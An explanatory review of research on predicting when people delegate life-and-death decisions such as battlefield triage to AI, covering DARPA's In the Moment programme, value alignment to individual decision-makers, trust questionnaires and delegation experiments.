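# Predicting when people will delegate high-stakes decisions to AI: measuring trust, personal traits and alignment in triage and cyber defence

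## What is being predicted, and why triage is the test case

Delegating a decision to an AI means giving it the authority to decide, not just asking its advice. Psychologists and computer scientists are trying to predict when people will delegate life-and-death decisions, who will do so, and to which AI. Much of the evidence comes from emergency medicine, especially from In the Moment, a research programme announced in 2022 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

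A car has hit a thief and someone who was trying to stop the thief, and only one medic is there to treat them. One medic might treat the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious, while another might start with the person who stepped in, on the ground that someone hurt while doing the right thing has the stronger claim. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave this case to a language model (the kind of AI that generates text). With no instruction about values, the model treated the thief first and cited the severity of the injuries. When instructed to favour patients of greater moral merit, the same model treated the other person first. The aim is to predict which of these two versions of the model, if either, a medic would leave in charge.

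### The terms

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when there is not enough care for all of them at once. On a battlefield, the order also depends on the tactical situation and the mission, according to *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA's invitation to research teams to bid for the programme. Civilian hospitals also have to triage. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas fired into a crowd of about 22,000 concertgoers, and one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with penetrating gunshot wounds. A small team of doctors and nurses had to sort them over the next several hours. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses the shooting as an example of staff having to decide with little experience of the exact problem, no good guidance, and often no option that promises even a satisfactory outcome.

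Many triage decisions are straightforward, such as treating a patient who cannot breathe before one with a sprained wrist. DARPA calls a decision difficult when trusted experts disagree on the right answer and have to decide under uncertainty, time pressure or scarcity. They disagree partly because they have different decision-making attributes, which are measurable tendencies, other than skill, that shape how a person makes such decisions. (DARPA calls them key decision-maker attributes, or KDMAs.) In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) drew six of them from earlier psychology and from interviews with triage experts. The six include the tendency to stick to protocol even when it wastes time, the tendency to stay with the current patient, and "moral desert", the tendency at work in the case of the thief.

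Trust, reliance and delegation are easy to confuse, but a medic with triage software could show any one of them without the others. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another's decisions. The definition goes back to the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who wrote in 1995 that the willingness holds whether or not one can monitor the other party. Reliance is observed behaviour, as when the medic follows the software's recommendation but could have overruled it. Delegation is handing over the task, as when the medic tells the software to manage the queue and leaves to operate. Smith and colleagues stress that delegation involves some loss of control. If the software then decides and acts without anyone approving each decision, the human is "off the loop".

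Older research on trust and reliance is of limited use for predicting delegation. Most of those studies kept the human as the decision-maker and the AI as an assistant, according to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of where people want AI agents to take the lead. Unlike someone taking advice, who can refuse it case by case, someone who delegates has to judge the decision-maker beforehand, without knowing which cases will come up.

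DARPA tends to merge trust with delegation. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the trust that interests the programme as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Matt Turek was the programme's first manager, so this counts as the official usage. It is awkward for prediction, because if trust is willingness to delegate, it predicts delegation by definition. In practice, DARPA planned to measure the two separately, with a questionnaire for trust and a choice between decision-makers for delegation.

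### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

People usually decide whether to hand a job to a machine by looking at how often it gets the job wrong, which requires an answer key. Developers of image-recognition software have one in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because people agree on what the photographs show. There is no answer key for the case of the thief and the person who stepped in, because the two medics disagree. Software that scores full marks by one medic's view would score zero by the other's. DARPA concludes that in such fields "a different basis for trust must be found".

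Developers could instead program the values into an AI beforehand. This works for self-driving cars, since the rules of the road change little from day to day. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek argues that fixed values would not suit combat, where a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next.

The programme took its starting point from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ or a tumour lies, so there is no true outline to check an algorithm's against. Researchers instead compare the algorithm's outline with the spread of outlines that experts have drawn. If it falls within that spread over many trials, they call its performance comparable to a human's. In the Moment applies the same method to decisions. Experts work through hard scenarios, and researchers record the spread of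 the experts' attributes, then see where a machine's answers to the same scenarios fall relative to that spread.

This gets round the missing answer key, but only part of the way. A machine inside the spread decides as *some* respected expert would. The medic at the scene may be a different sort of expert, and may find its choices appalling. (Accuracy still counts for everything that does have a right answer, of course. No medic should hand the queue to software that cannot recognise a haemorrhage.)

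### The central hypothesis and its two rivals

The programme's central idea is therefore that people delegate more readily to a decision-maker who decides as they would. In DARPA's version, given in its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, algorithms that can be aligned will make a particular human more willing to trust AI with difficult decisions, and the human expresses that trust by delegating. "Aligned" here means tuned to one person's or group's way of deciding, not safe or well-behaved in general. The hypothesis also applies to human decision-makers. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, of trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, describes the idea as people delegating more readily to "someone or something" that shares their priorities.

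The reasoning behind it starts from the model of trust that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman built around their definition. A person has some general propensity to trust and sees signs of trustworthiness in the other party. Together these produce a degree of trust. The person then weighs that trust against the risk they perceive, takes the risk if the trust is greater, and learns from the outcome. DARPA counts shared human attributes among the signs of trustworthiness, and treats the alignment score, a measure of how closely a machine's decisions match a person's, as a stand-in for perceived risk. The intuition is that a medic who knows the machine would choose as she would has less to fear from what it does when she isn't watching.

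Two other things might predict delegation as well or better. One is the person's general traits. Smith and colleagues list preference for control, fear of betrayal, overconfidence, loss aversion and a habit of trusting one's own judgement over other people's. Such differences may help explain why earlier experiments disagree. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, partly because machines lack feeling. But Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer found in 2022 that people were more willing to delegate to an AI, because it had no motives of its own and so seemed less likely to betray them.

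The other rival explanation is that people delegate decisions to whatever seems competent, and that similarity matters little. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reviews studies that follow people over time, in which willingness to delegate rises as AI becomes more capable. This fits the competence explanation, but much of the evidence comes from surveys and hypothetical situations, which may not reliably predict what people do under pressure.

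The three explanations predict different choices when two medics who disagree about the thief each consider both versions of the software. If the choice depends on general traits, a medic who hates giving up control will be reluctant to use either version, and a more easy-going colleague will accept either. If it depends on competence, both medics will favour whichever version looks more capable. They will favour opposite versions only if matching matters. In statistical terms, the three explanations are an effect of the person, an effect of the machine, and an interaction between the two.

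All three effects can be present at once, and one can be mistaken for another. A medic who sees the software make a choice they disagree with may conclude that it is bad at triage. The match would then affect delegation through perceived competence, which a study would miss if it didn't measure that perception. In DARPA's design, the untuned baseline AI used for comparison can be the same algorithm with the human attributes switched off, so actual skill should be about equal, but the medic may still think one version is more skilled than the other.

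### The In the Moment programme

DARPA announced the programme in March 2022 and named its research teams in June 2023, in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology identify and measure the attributes that distinguish one decision-maker from another. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms. CACI International designs and runs the evaluation. DARPA deliberately separated this role by barring any firm from both doing the work and evaluating it. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, ethics and law. By October 2024, Patrick Shafto had replaced Turek as manager.

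On its current programme page DARPA lists four goals. Researchers are to find a way of characterizing how different people decide when the stakes are high, build virtual-reality tests that reproduce some of the real pressures, and produce algorithms that they can align with a group or an individual. The last goal is the most ambitious, a theory of alignment that predicts decisions and delegation across different fields. (The page now has "super intelligence (SI)" where one would expect "AI". The subject is the same. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order in September 2026 told US agencies to swap the terms.)

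The original plan had two phases. In the first, lasting 24 months, the teams would study triage in small military units far from a hospital and align algorithms with a group of trusted experts. In the second, lasting 18 months, they would study mass-casualty events, where the injured overwhelm the care available, and align an algorithm with one particular person.

The change from group to individual affects how well the central hypothesis fits. DARPA gives two examples of eventual use. In one, soldiers with little medical training use software modelled on a pool of experienced experts. In the other, the head of a combat hospital, who would probably have to answer for the software's decisions, has it tuned to her own way of deciding. The hypothesis fits the hospital commander well, because the software resembles the person delegating to it. It fits the soldiers much less well, because the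 software resembles experts they may never have met. The soldiers might accept it out of respect for expertise, without sharing the experts' priorities.

To test the whole chain, DARPA proposed an evaluation in which triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned AI, a baseline AI and a human, without knowing which was which, and say which they would delegate to. The target was for them to prefer the aligned AI to the baseline 60% of the time in Phase 1 and 85% in Phase 2, though one passage of DARPA's document gives 80% for Phase 2. Chance alone would give 50%, so the first target was modest. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead presents these figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a far larger claim, because a medic may prefer one AI to another and still not want to delegate to either.

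The second phase began in April 2025 and covered cyber security as well as triage, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The evaluation team has since reported that a closer match predicted both trust and delegation among 64 military medical staff (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*).

### The 2025 call for traits that predict trust

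A machine can match a person only on attributes that someone has measured. Which attributes matter is still an open question. In August 2025, DARPA asked small businesses to help answer it through a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) solicitation titled "Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making". The solicitation closed on 24 September and was open only to teams that already had a defensible framework and earlier research behind it.

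DARPA wanted a model that uses a person's attributes to predict what they will choose in a difficult decision and whether they will delegate it. Teams were to study delegation to other humans as well as to algorithms. A trait that predicts both probably concerns handing over control in general and has little to do with AI. DARPA also asked teams to test the premise that such attributes exist, can be measured and can be linked to people's decisions. All of this work depends on that premise, because a machine can't be matched to a medic's priorities if they shift from one day to the next.

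DARPA's answers to bidders' questions show how unsettled the field is. Bidders asked twice whether there is a canonical set of attributes. DARPA said no both times, and said the research aimed to produce a set that predicts trust. It welcomed different approaches to "trust, levels of trust, and delegation" without defining the levels. A medic might let software order the queue but not withdraw treatment, and a yes-or-no measure of trust would miss the difference. DARPA preferred military participants but would accept comparable civilians. It prescribed no field of study and promised no data. It said a key criterion for judging bids would be whether the model predicts trust.

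### The steps of a study

A study that sets out to predict delegation has to do roughly the following:

1. Decide what behaviour will count as delegation.
2. Measure trust separately, through questionnaires and through behaviour.
3. Choose whose trust to measure.
4. Measure the general traits that might predict delegation by themselves.
5. Profile how each participant makes difficult decisions.
6. Score how closely each machine matches that profile.
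7. Test whether the score predicts trust and delegation.
8. Reproduce the time pressure, missing information and disagreement of real cases.
9. Build the prediction and check it on people who played no part in building it.
10. Try the same measures in another field, such as cyber defence.
11. Judge whether the machine deserves the delegation it gets.

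## Choosing what counts as delegation

Researchers studying delegation must first choose what participants will do. Participants might rate their willingness to delegate, or pick one of two decision-makers. They might choose between an AI and deciding for themselves, either as an exercise or with real consequences. Or they might work with the same AI over many rounds and decide each time whether it keeps its authority. These options are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of delegation to the strongest. The stronger measures cost more, studies that use them include fewer people, and they aren't necessary for some questions.

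### Stated willingness

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed a survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" on a four-point scale. Only a questionnaire can reach that many people, and it works well for comparing groups. Countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points, even after adjusting for respondents' trust in online information, mood and outlook on life.

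Such a scale is a much poorer guide to what any one respondent would do. Agreeing has no consequences, and respondents have to imagine the AI doctor for themselves, so two people who give the same answer may be picturing very different systems. The wording of the statements also matters. People were most willing to accept an AI companion and least willing to accept an AI doctor, but the companion only helped with day-to-day tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect how much authority the AI had in each statement.

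A trust rating is an even less direct measure of delegation. In a pilot for In the Moment, Smith and colleagues asked 263 civilians to rate their trust in a "synthetic decision-maker" on a five-point scale, but didn't give them the option to delegate anything to it.

### Choosing between two decision-makers

In a forced choice, participants see how two decision-makers handled the same cases and must say which one they would delegate to. DARPA's comparison of aligned and baseline AI uses this method. Because everyone has to pick, a general reluctance to delegate doesn't affect the result. Even a slight preference can be detected, so the method is an efficient way to test whether alignment with the participant matters.

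It also shows only which AI people prefer, not whether they would delegate to either. Suppose 85 out of 100 medics choose the aligned AI over the baseline, which would meet DARPA's target for Phase 2. That result could come from 100 medics who would all gladly hand over the queue, or from 100 who would all refuse to let either AI near a patient and picked the one they disliked less.

The options offered can also change the answer in other ways. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray described a child hit by a car whose parents could not be reached. Surgery might save him from permanent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. Of 100 participants, 4 wanted a computer system to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice. With only the first two options, those 64 would have had to choose one,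 and the data would not have shown that they wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's help.

In another of their experiments, participants chose between the doctor and the computer alone. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. Other participants read about just one decision-maker and rated how acceptable it was for that one to decide. The higher success rate made no detectable difference to their ratings. People seem to notice an advantage mainly when they can compare the options. A medic in the field may have one AI and nothing to compare it with, so a forced choice could exaggerate how much a better match would matter there.

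### Refusals and levels of authority

The obvious remedy is to let participants refuse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 121 people both kinds of choice, first without the option to refuse and then with it.

Participants first answered a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to assign each person three AI advisors. Take someone who values kindness to friends above achievement and has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One advisor matched both the person's decision and their reasons, and recommended going because being there shows you care. Another matched only the decision, and recommended going because it is good for your reputation. The third matched only the reasons, and recommended staying at home because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend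 yourself.

For each of eight dilemmas, participants had to choose which advisor they would rather ask. They chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people want a machine that decides as they would, because the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and it may not be what that person would have done. People may also like to hear an opposing view when they make the final decision themselves.

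The participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as making an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job applicants. They could consult an advisor, have it draft a message for them to check, or let it act on their behalf. This time they could also answer "None of them", which they did in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting.

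Strictly, only letting the advisor act is delegation. The sound comparison is between consulting and acting, because both involved the same six tasks. Drafting meant replying to friends who wanted advice, so the 27% figure reflects a change of task as well as a change of role.

These refusals show how much a forced choice can mislead. Of the 121 participants, 28 never let any advisor act for them, yet all 28 had named a preferred advisor for each of the eight dilemmas.

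It is harder to tell from this study whether a match makes people delegate more. When participants let an advisor act, their choices split almost evenly among the three advisors. But every advisor matched them in some way, and the study had no untuned or fully mismatched advisor for comparison. The choices were also all hypothetical. People with a strong preference for one value over its rival refused more often to consult an advisor or use its draft, but they were not detectably more likely to refuse to let one act. A trait that predicts refusal at one level of authority may therefore not predict it at the next.

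The same method would suit triage. Software might suggest an order of treatment, set the order unless the medic objects, or send staff to patients without asking anyone. Medics would see the same patients at each level of delegation and could always refuse. The outcome would be the highest level each medic accepts, which would define the "levels of trust" that DARPA left open.

### Handing over a real decision

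People may not do what they say they would. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments from Karlsruhe, Germany, with a total of 5,639 participants. Most of them faced a real decision between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. If they did nothing, the money went to the net.

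Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over, some to an AI and others to another participant. Nobody had both options. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers then picked about one participant in ten and paid out the donation.

In the first experiment, whose participants were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a human. The second experiment used samples representative of the German and US populations by age and gender, and 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a human.

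The second experiment also had a purely hypothetical version, which makes it possible to compare stated and real delegation directly:

| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% | 13.8 points |
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% | 5.2 points |

A researcher who ran only the hypothetical version would have got the direction right but the size badly wrong. The two versions differed in more than their stakes. In the hypothetical one, participants who kept the decision never had to make it, so delegating spared them nothing. But if people had simply wanted to avoid the choice, making the donation real should have raised delegation to humans too, but delegation to humans fell.

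About 70% of people decided for themselves even when the decision involved a real donation and an AI was available, so these figures don't mean that most people want an AI to make moral decisions for them.

### Why the experiments disagree

The Karlsruhe result agrees with *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022), which also found a preference for AI, especially when a decision could lead to losses. The Karlsruhe result conflicts with Bigman and Gray's experiments on driving, parole, surgery and a drone strike, in which participants favoured the human even when the outcome was good. In the surgery experiment, when an injured child's operation succeeded, participants rated the computer's right to decide at 2.71 out of 5 and the doctor's at 3.43.

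The participant's role is probably part of the answer. Bigman and Gray's participants judged who should decide about somebody else's surgery, and if they rejected the machine, they didn't have to decide themselves. In Karlsruhe, participants had to make the decision themselves unless they delegated it. Hüholt and Szech argue that people in this position have a reason to view AI more favourably, because it offers a way out of a hard choice. In their second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, against 17% of those who found it very easy.

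Real stakes seem to strengthen the preference for AI, but they can't explain the whole conflict, because people also preferred the AI in the hypothetical version. Growing familiarity with chatbots since 2018 can't fully explain it either, because Candrian and Scherer published their result before ChatGPT came out.

The studies also differed in the human alternative, which may matter as much as the role. Bigman and Gray compared the machine with a doctor, a colonel or an expert committee. In the Karlsruhe study, the human delegate was a randomly drawn stranger. Someone could consistently prefer a doctor to a machine and a machine to a stranger.

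Candrian and Scherer link their result to fear of betrayal, but that can't fully explain the Karlsruhe results, because the delegate there had nothing to gain from either donation. Their finding about losses didn't hold in Karlsruhe either. When participants had to destroy one of two donation vouchers, 16.2% delegated to the AI, compared with 17.7% when they were awarding a donation.

Like the participants in Karlsruhe, medics are responsible for the decision and live with its consequences. But the person they could delegate to is a trained colleague, as in Bigman and Gray's stories. A study meant to predict delegation in triage should therefore put participants in the medic's role and offer another medic as the human alternative. Researchers can't put real patients at risk, but they can make the choice binding within the exercise, so that the software actually takes over the next simulated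 casualties if a participant delegates to it.

### Delegating before or after seeing the answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) compared delegating to an AI before seeing its answer with taking its advice afterwards. It measured both in the same 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams alongside AI agents.

In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question with clues that grew easier, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in with an answer. A wrong answer barred the whole team from trying that question again and could lose the team points. Between questions, a team could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted amounted to delegation, because it could then answer for the team without anyone checking. In the other part, the humans first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AIs, with explanations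 and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt a suggestion.

Muting an AI and taking its advice depended on different things. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. One team asked to mute an AI immediately after it buzzed in early and answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. When teams revised an answer after seeing suggestions, they mostly went by whether the AIs agreed with each other (55% of decisions) or by their own knowledge (35%). They relied on an AI's reputation in only 2%. Muted AIs still made suggestions in this part of the game, so a team could take advice from an AI it wouldn't allow to answer. Data on who takes an AI's advice may therefore poorly predict who will delegate to it, even with the same people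 and the same AIs.

Watching people over many rounds also shows when they take authority back, which a single choice can't show. Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted their AIs with the best moment to do so, judged in hindsight. Teams hit that moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of their decisions came too late. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. Delegation was the default in this study and teams had to act to end it, whereas participants in Karlsruhe had to act to begin it. That difference alone means the rates from the two designs are not comparable.

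Unlike quiz players, medics in a difficult case don't soon find out whether they were right, because a patient may die even after a good decision. They would have to judge the software's record by whether its choices look right to them. A match with their own priorities might then influence them the way accuracy influenced the quiz players.

One repeated experiment gives some reason to doubt that people prefer to delegate to an algorithm that imitates them. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from TWI, an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, reports that participants could choose between lotteries themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. Most were happy to delegate to one that picked the highest average payout, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they had chosen before. They were also more inclined to drop the imitating algorithm after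 a round that paid nothing. Lotteries have a defensible best answer, so participants may have felt that their own choices weren't worth copying. Triage has no such answer, so imitation may appeal more there, but we can't assume that it will.

### Hiding that the decision-maker is an AI

Participants in all these experiments knew when they were dealing with a machine, but in DARPA's proposed evaluation they would not. Hiding the decision-maker's identity, or blinding, keeps people's expectations of AI from affecting how they judge its decisions. Myers and Everett (2025) report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect an AI advisor to favour whatever does the most good overall, and that they distrust advisors who reason this way. A medic with this expectation might see cold calculation in an AI's choice that she would call good judgement in a colleague.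 If she doesn't know who made the choice, she can judge only by the decisions and any explanations that come with them.

Blinding can also be partial. Gor and colleagues gave their AIs nicknames such as "Magicarp", which hid the underlying models and their reputations but not the fact that they were AIs.

A blinded study does not measure the effect of labelling the delegate as an AI or a human, and the Karlsruhe results suggest that this effect can be large. Participants there knew almost nothing about the delegate except whether it was an AI or another participant, yet delegation differed by about ten points. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people similar to the human delegates.

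Researchers can't correct for this by a fixed amount, because the label counted against the machine in Bigman and Gray's studies and in its favour in Karlsruhe. The label might also change how much a match matters. Medics could want a human stand-in to share their priorities but ask only that a machine be competent. In real use they will know they are handing over to software, so a blinded study measures how they respond to its decisions but not whether they would delegate to it.

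A study can measure both by showing the same decisions to two groups, one with true labels and one with none. The difference between the groups is the effect of the label. The study should also ask the blinded group to guess which decision-maker was the AI, since stilted explanations or unusually consistent choices may give it away.

The right measure depends on the question:

| Research question | Outcome measure | What it leaves open |
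|---|---|---|
| How do attitudes differ between countries or professions? | Agreement with a statement, on a scale | What people would actually do |
| Do people think a machine should be allowed to decide? | Rating of how acceptable it is | Whether they would hand over a decision of their own |
| Which of two AIs do people prefer? | Forced choice between them | Whether they would delegate to either |
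| Would people delegate at all? | Choice between an AI and keeping the decision | Whether they would do so with something at stake |
| How much authority would they give up? | The same cases at several levels of authority, with an option to refuse | Whether those limits hold under pressure |
| Do people delegate when it counts? | Binding hand-over with real consequences | Whether they would do it again after seeing the results |
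| When do people take authority back? | Repeated choices with feedback | What they would do where nobody can say which decision was right |
| Does a match matter, apart from the AI label? | Blinded choice, with an option to refuse | How people respond once they know it is an AI |
| What difference does the label make? | The same decisions with and without labels | Which belief about AI is responsible |

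## Measuring trust with questionnaires and behaviour

The next step is to measure trust separately from delegation, and many questionnaires exist for this. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reviewed questionnaires on trust in automation and found too many competing constructs and very uneven validation. A medic could answer consistently and still score high on one questionnaire and low on another, because the two measure different things.

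### Three layers of trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers, which Patton (2023) summarises in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Dispositional trust is a lasting tendency to trust machines whatever the context, and it varies with culture and age. Situational trust depends on the task, the risks and the person's current state, including mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. A medic who likes new technology might still be wary of triage software in a mass-casualty event, then trust it more after watching it handle thirty patients.

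Each layer calls for its own instrument, given at its own moment:

| Layer | Instrument | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A propensity-to-trust scale, usually six items | Before participants meet the AI |
| Situational | Situational Trust Scale, eight items (six in the version for self-driving cars) | Straight after a particular scene or task |
| Learned | Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, twelve items | After participants have used or watched the AI |

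Propensity scales ask people how far they agree that, for example, they tend to trust machines, and researchers average the answers. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath and colleagues used a propensity scale with an internal consistency of about 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. Internal consistency is how closely the answers to different items move together, and a high figure doesn't prove that the items measure the right thing. People who scored high on the scale generally trusted the AI systems in the study more, while a tendency to trust other people made little difference.

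The other two layers are harder to separate in practice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave participants both the situational scale and the checklist, and the trust scores correlated at 0.85. The participants had only watched a short video of each AI, so they had learned little about it beyond that one situation. The scores might correlate less among people with months of experience with an AI.

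### The twelve-item checklist

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on AI is still the checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express confidence, such as that the system is dependable, and five express suspicion, such as that it is deceptive.

Many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all twelve, which makes sense only if distrust is the exact opposite of trust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury thought it was, because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this on 1,485 Americans, who each watched one AI perform well and another perform badly. The AIs were a chatbot and a self-driving car. Trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a model with two factors fitted the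 answers clearly better than a model with one. However, the two-factor model missed one of the researchers' own thresholds for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues advise averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, and never combining them.

A combined score can hide the difference between someone who has little trust or distrust and someone who has a lot of both. For example, a medic who has never seen the software might give every item, on both trust and distrust, a 2 because she has no grounds for confidence or suspicion. A colleague who has used it for a year might give every item a 6 because he relies on it for burns but has seen it make terrible mistakes with children. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale, even though she needs a demonstration and he needs a better product.

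The two factors might simply reflect how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negatively worded, and people sometimes misread such items or answer them carelessly, which can create a second factor by itself. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the two scores also relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust. This doesn't rule out the wording explanation, because the emotion questionnaire also has positive and negative items. Reporting two scores is still safer, since anyone can combine them later.

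Checklist scores do differ between good and bad systems. Average trust was 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for the one that made errors such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. McGrath and colleagues found similarly large differences using written descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical diagnosis app. In their study, trust scores and a few background variables explained over 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. This result is less impressive than it sounds because intention was measured with another set of questionnaire items, which participants answered straight after the trust items.

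### Scales built for AI

In *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) object that most older scales measure trustworthiness (what people think of the system) rather than trust (their attitude to following its advice). They also find the older wording too general, because patients can't say much about whether a chatbot behaves in an underhanded way.

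Their ten-item scale instead covers following the advice. The trust items concern expecting the advice to help and feeling reassured by it, and the distrust items concern expecting harm and feeling uneasy. In the validation study, 385 people in Britain each read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then saw an AI's advice and chose again. The task resembles triage, but the participants were laypeople and considered one patient at a time. Trust correlated at 0.37 with switching to the AI's recommendation. A four-item version, TAIGHA-S, correlated at 0.96 with the full scale and had an internal consistency of 0.88.

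Other new scales divide trust into more parts, but people don't always treat the parts as distinct. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale with separate items on an AI's benevolence and integrity, but the two correlated at 0.97, so the study merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate. Keeping competence separate may help with prediction, because in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a conversational AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people relied on it.

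Developers of these scales often check them against how much people use AI. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), scores on a four-factor scale correlated at 0.44 with frequency of use, but also at 0.38 with self-reported addiction tendencies. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) tested a ten-item scale on 934 people and found that scores were much more strongly linked to how well people thought they understood AI than to how often they used it. All these measures are self-reported, so some of the correlation may come from how people tend to answer questionnaires. These checks don't show whether either scale would predict a medic's decision to let AI triage a queue of patients.

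### Measuring trust from behaviour

Behavioural measures avoid self-report, but researchers use the same words for different calculations. "Reliance" is the least consistently used. In this field it generally means any use of a machine's output, but it can also mean one of the narrower quantities below.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Share of the machine's alerts or prompts that the person acts on |
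| Reliance, for alarm systems | Share of the machine's all-clears that the person accepts |
| Reliance, for systems that take over a task | Share of the time that the automation is on |
| Delegation | Share of tasks that the person hands over without a prompt |
| Agreement rate | Share of the person's final decisions that match the machine's |
| Switch rate | Among cases where the person first chose differently, the share where they changed to the machine's choice |
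| Checking | Time or number of glances spent on the machine or the data behind its answer |
| Intervention | Number of times the person overrides the machine or takes back control |

The agreement rate is easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose a medic and the software independently make the same choice in 14 of 20 cases, and the medic switches to the software's choice in 3 of the other 6. Her agreement rate is 85%, but her switch rate is only 50%. The agreement rate is higher mostly because their initial choices usually matched. Treating agreement as trust would be a serious error in research on matching people to AI, because a closely matched AI would get a high agreement rate even if the medic ignored it completely.

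People who trust a machine less tend to check it more. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, trust correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's recommendation and at −0.29 with using the underlying evidence. But a medic with nine casualties may skip checking for lack of time rather than out of trust.

### Seventeen military aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured dispositional trust, trust after use and behaviour in the same people. In this US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, 17 army aviators each completed four simulated trials of about five minutes. In each trial they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks, and a prompt suggested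 doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

The aviators filled in a propensity scale beforehand and the twelve-item checklist after every trial. The software recorded delegation (switching on automation unprompted), compliance (switching it on after a prompt) and reliance (the share of time it was on).

Scores on the two questionnaires were positively correlated, though only just significantly (p = 0.047). Neither questionnaire detectably predicted any of the three behaviours. For delegation, the p-values were 0.74 for propensity and 0.99 for the checklist. The aviators also used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation.

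The task did predict delegation. Each of the 17 aviators flew four trials, giving 68 opportunities to delegate each task. They delegated resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Compliance rose with mental workload. Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone can't predict how aviators will use automation.

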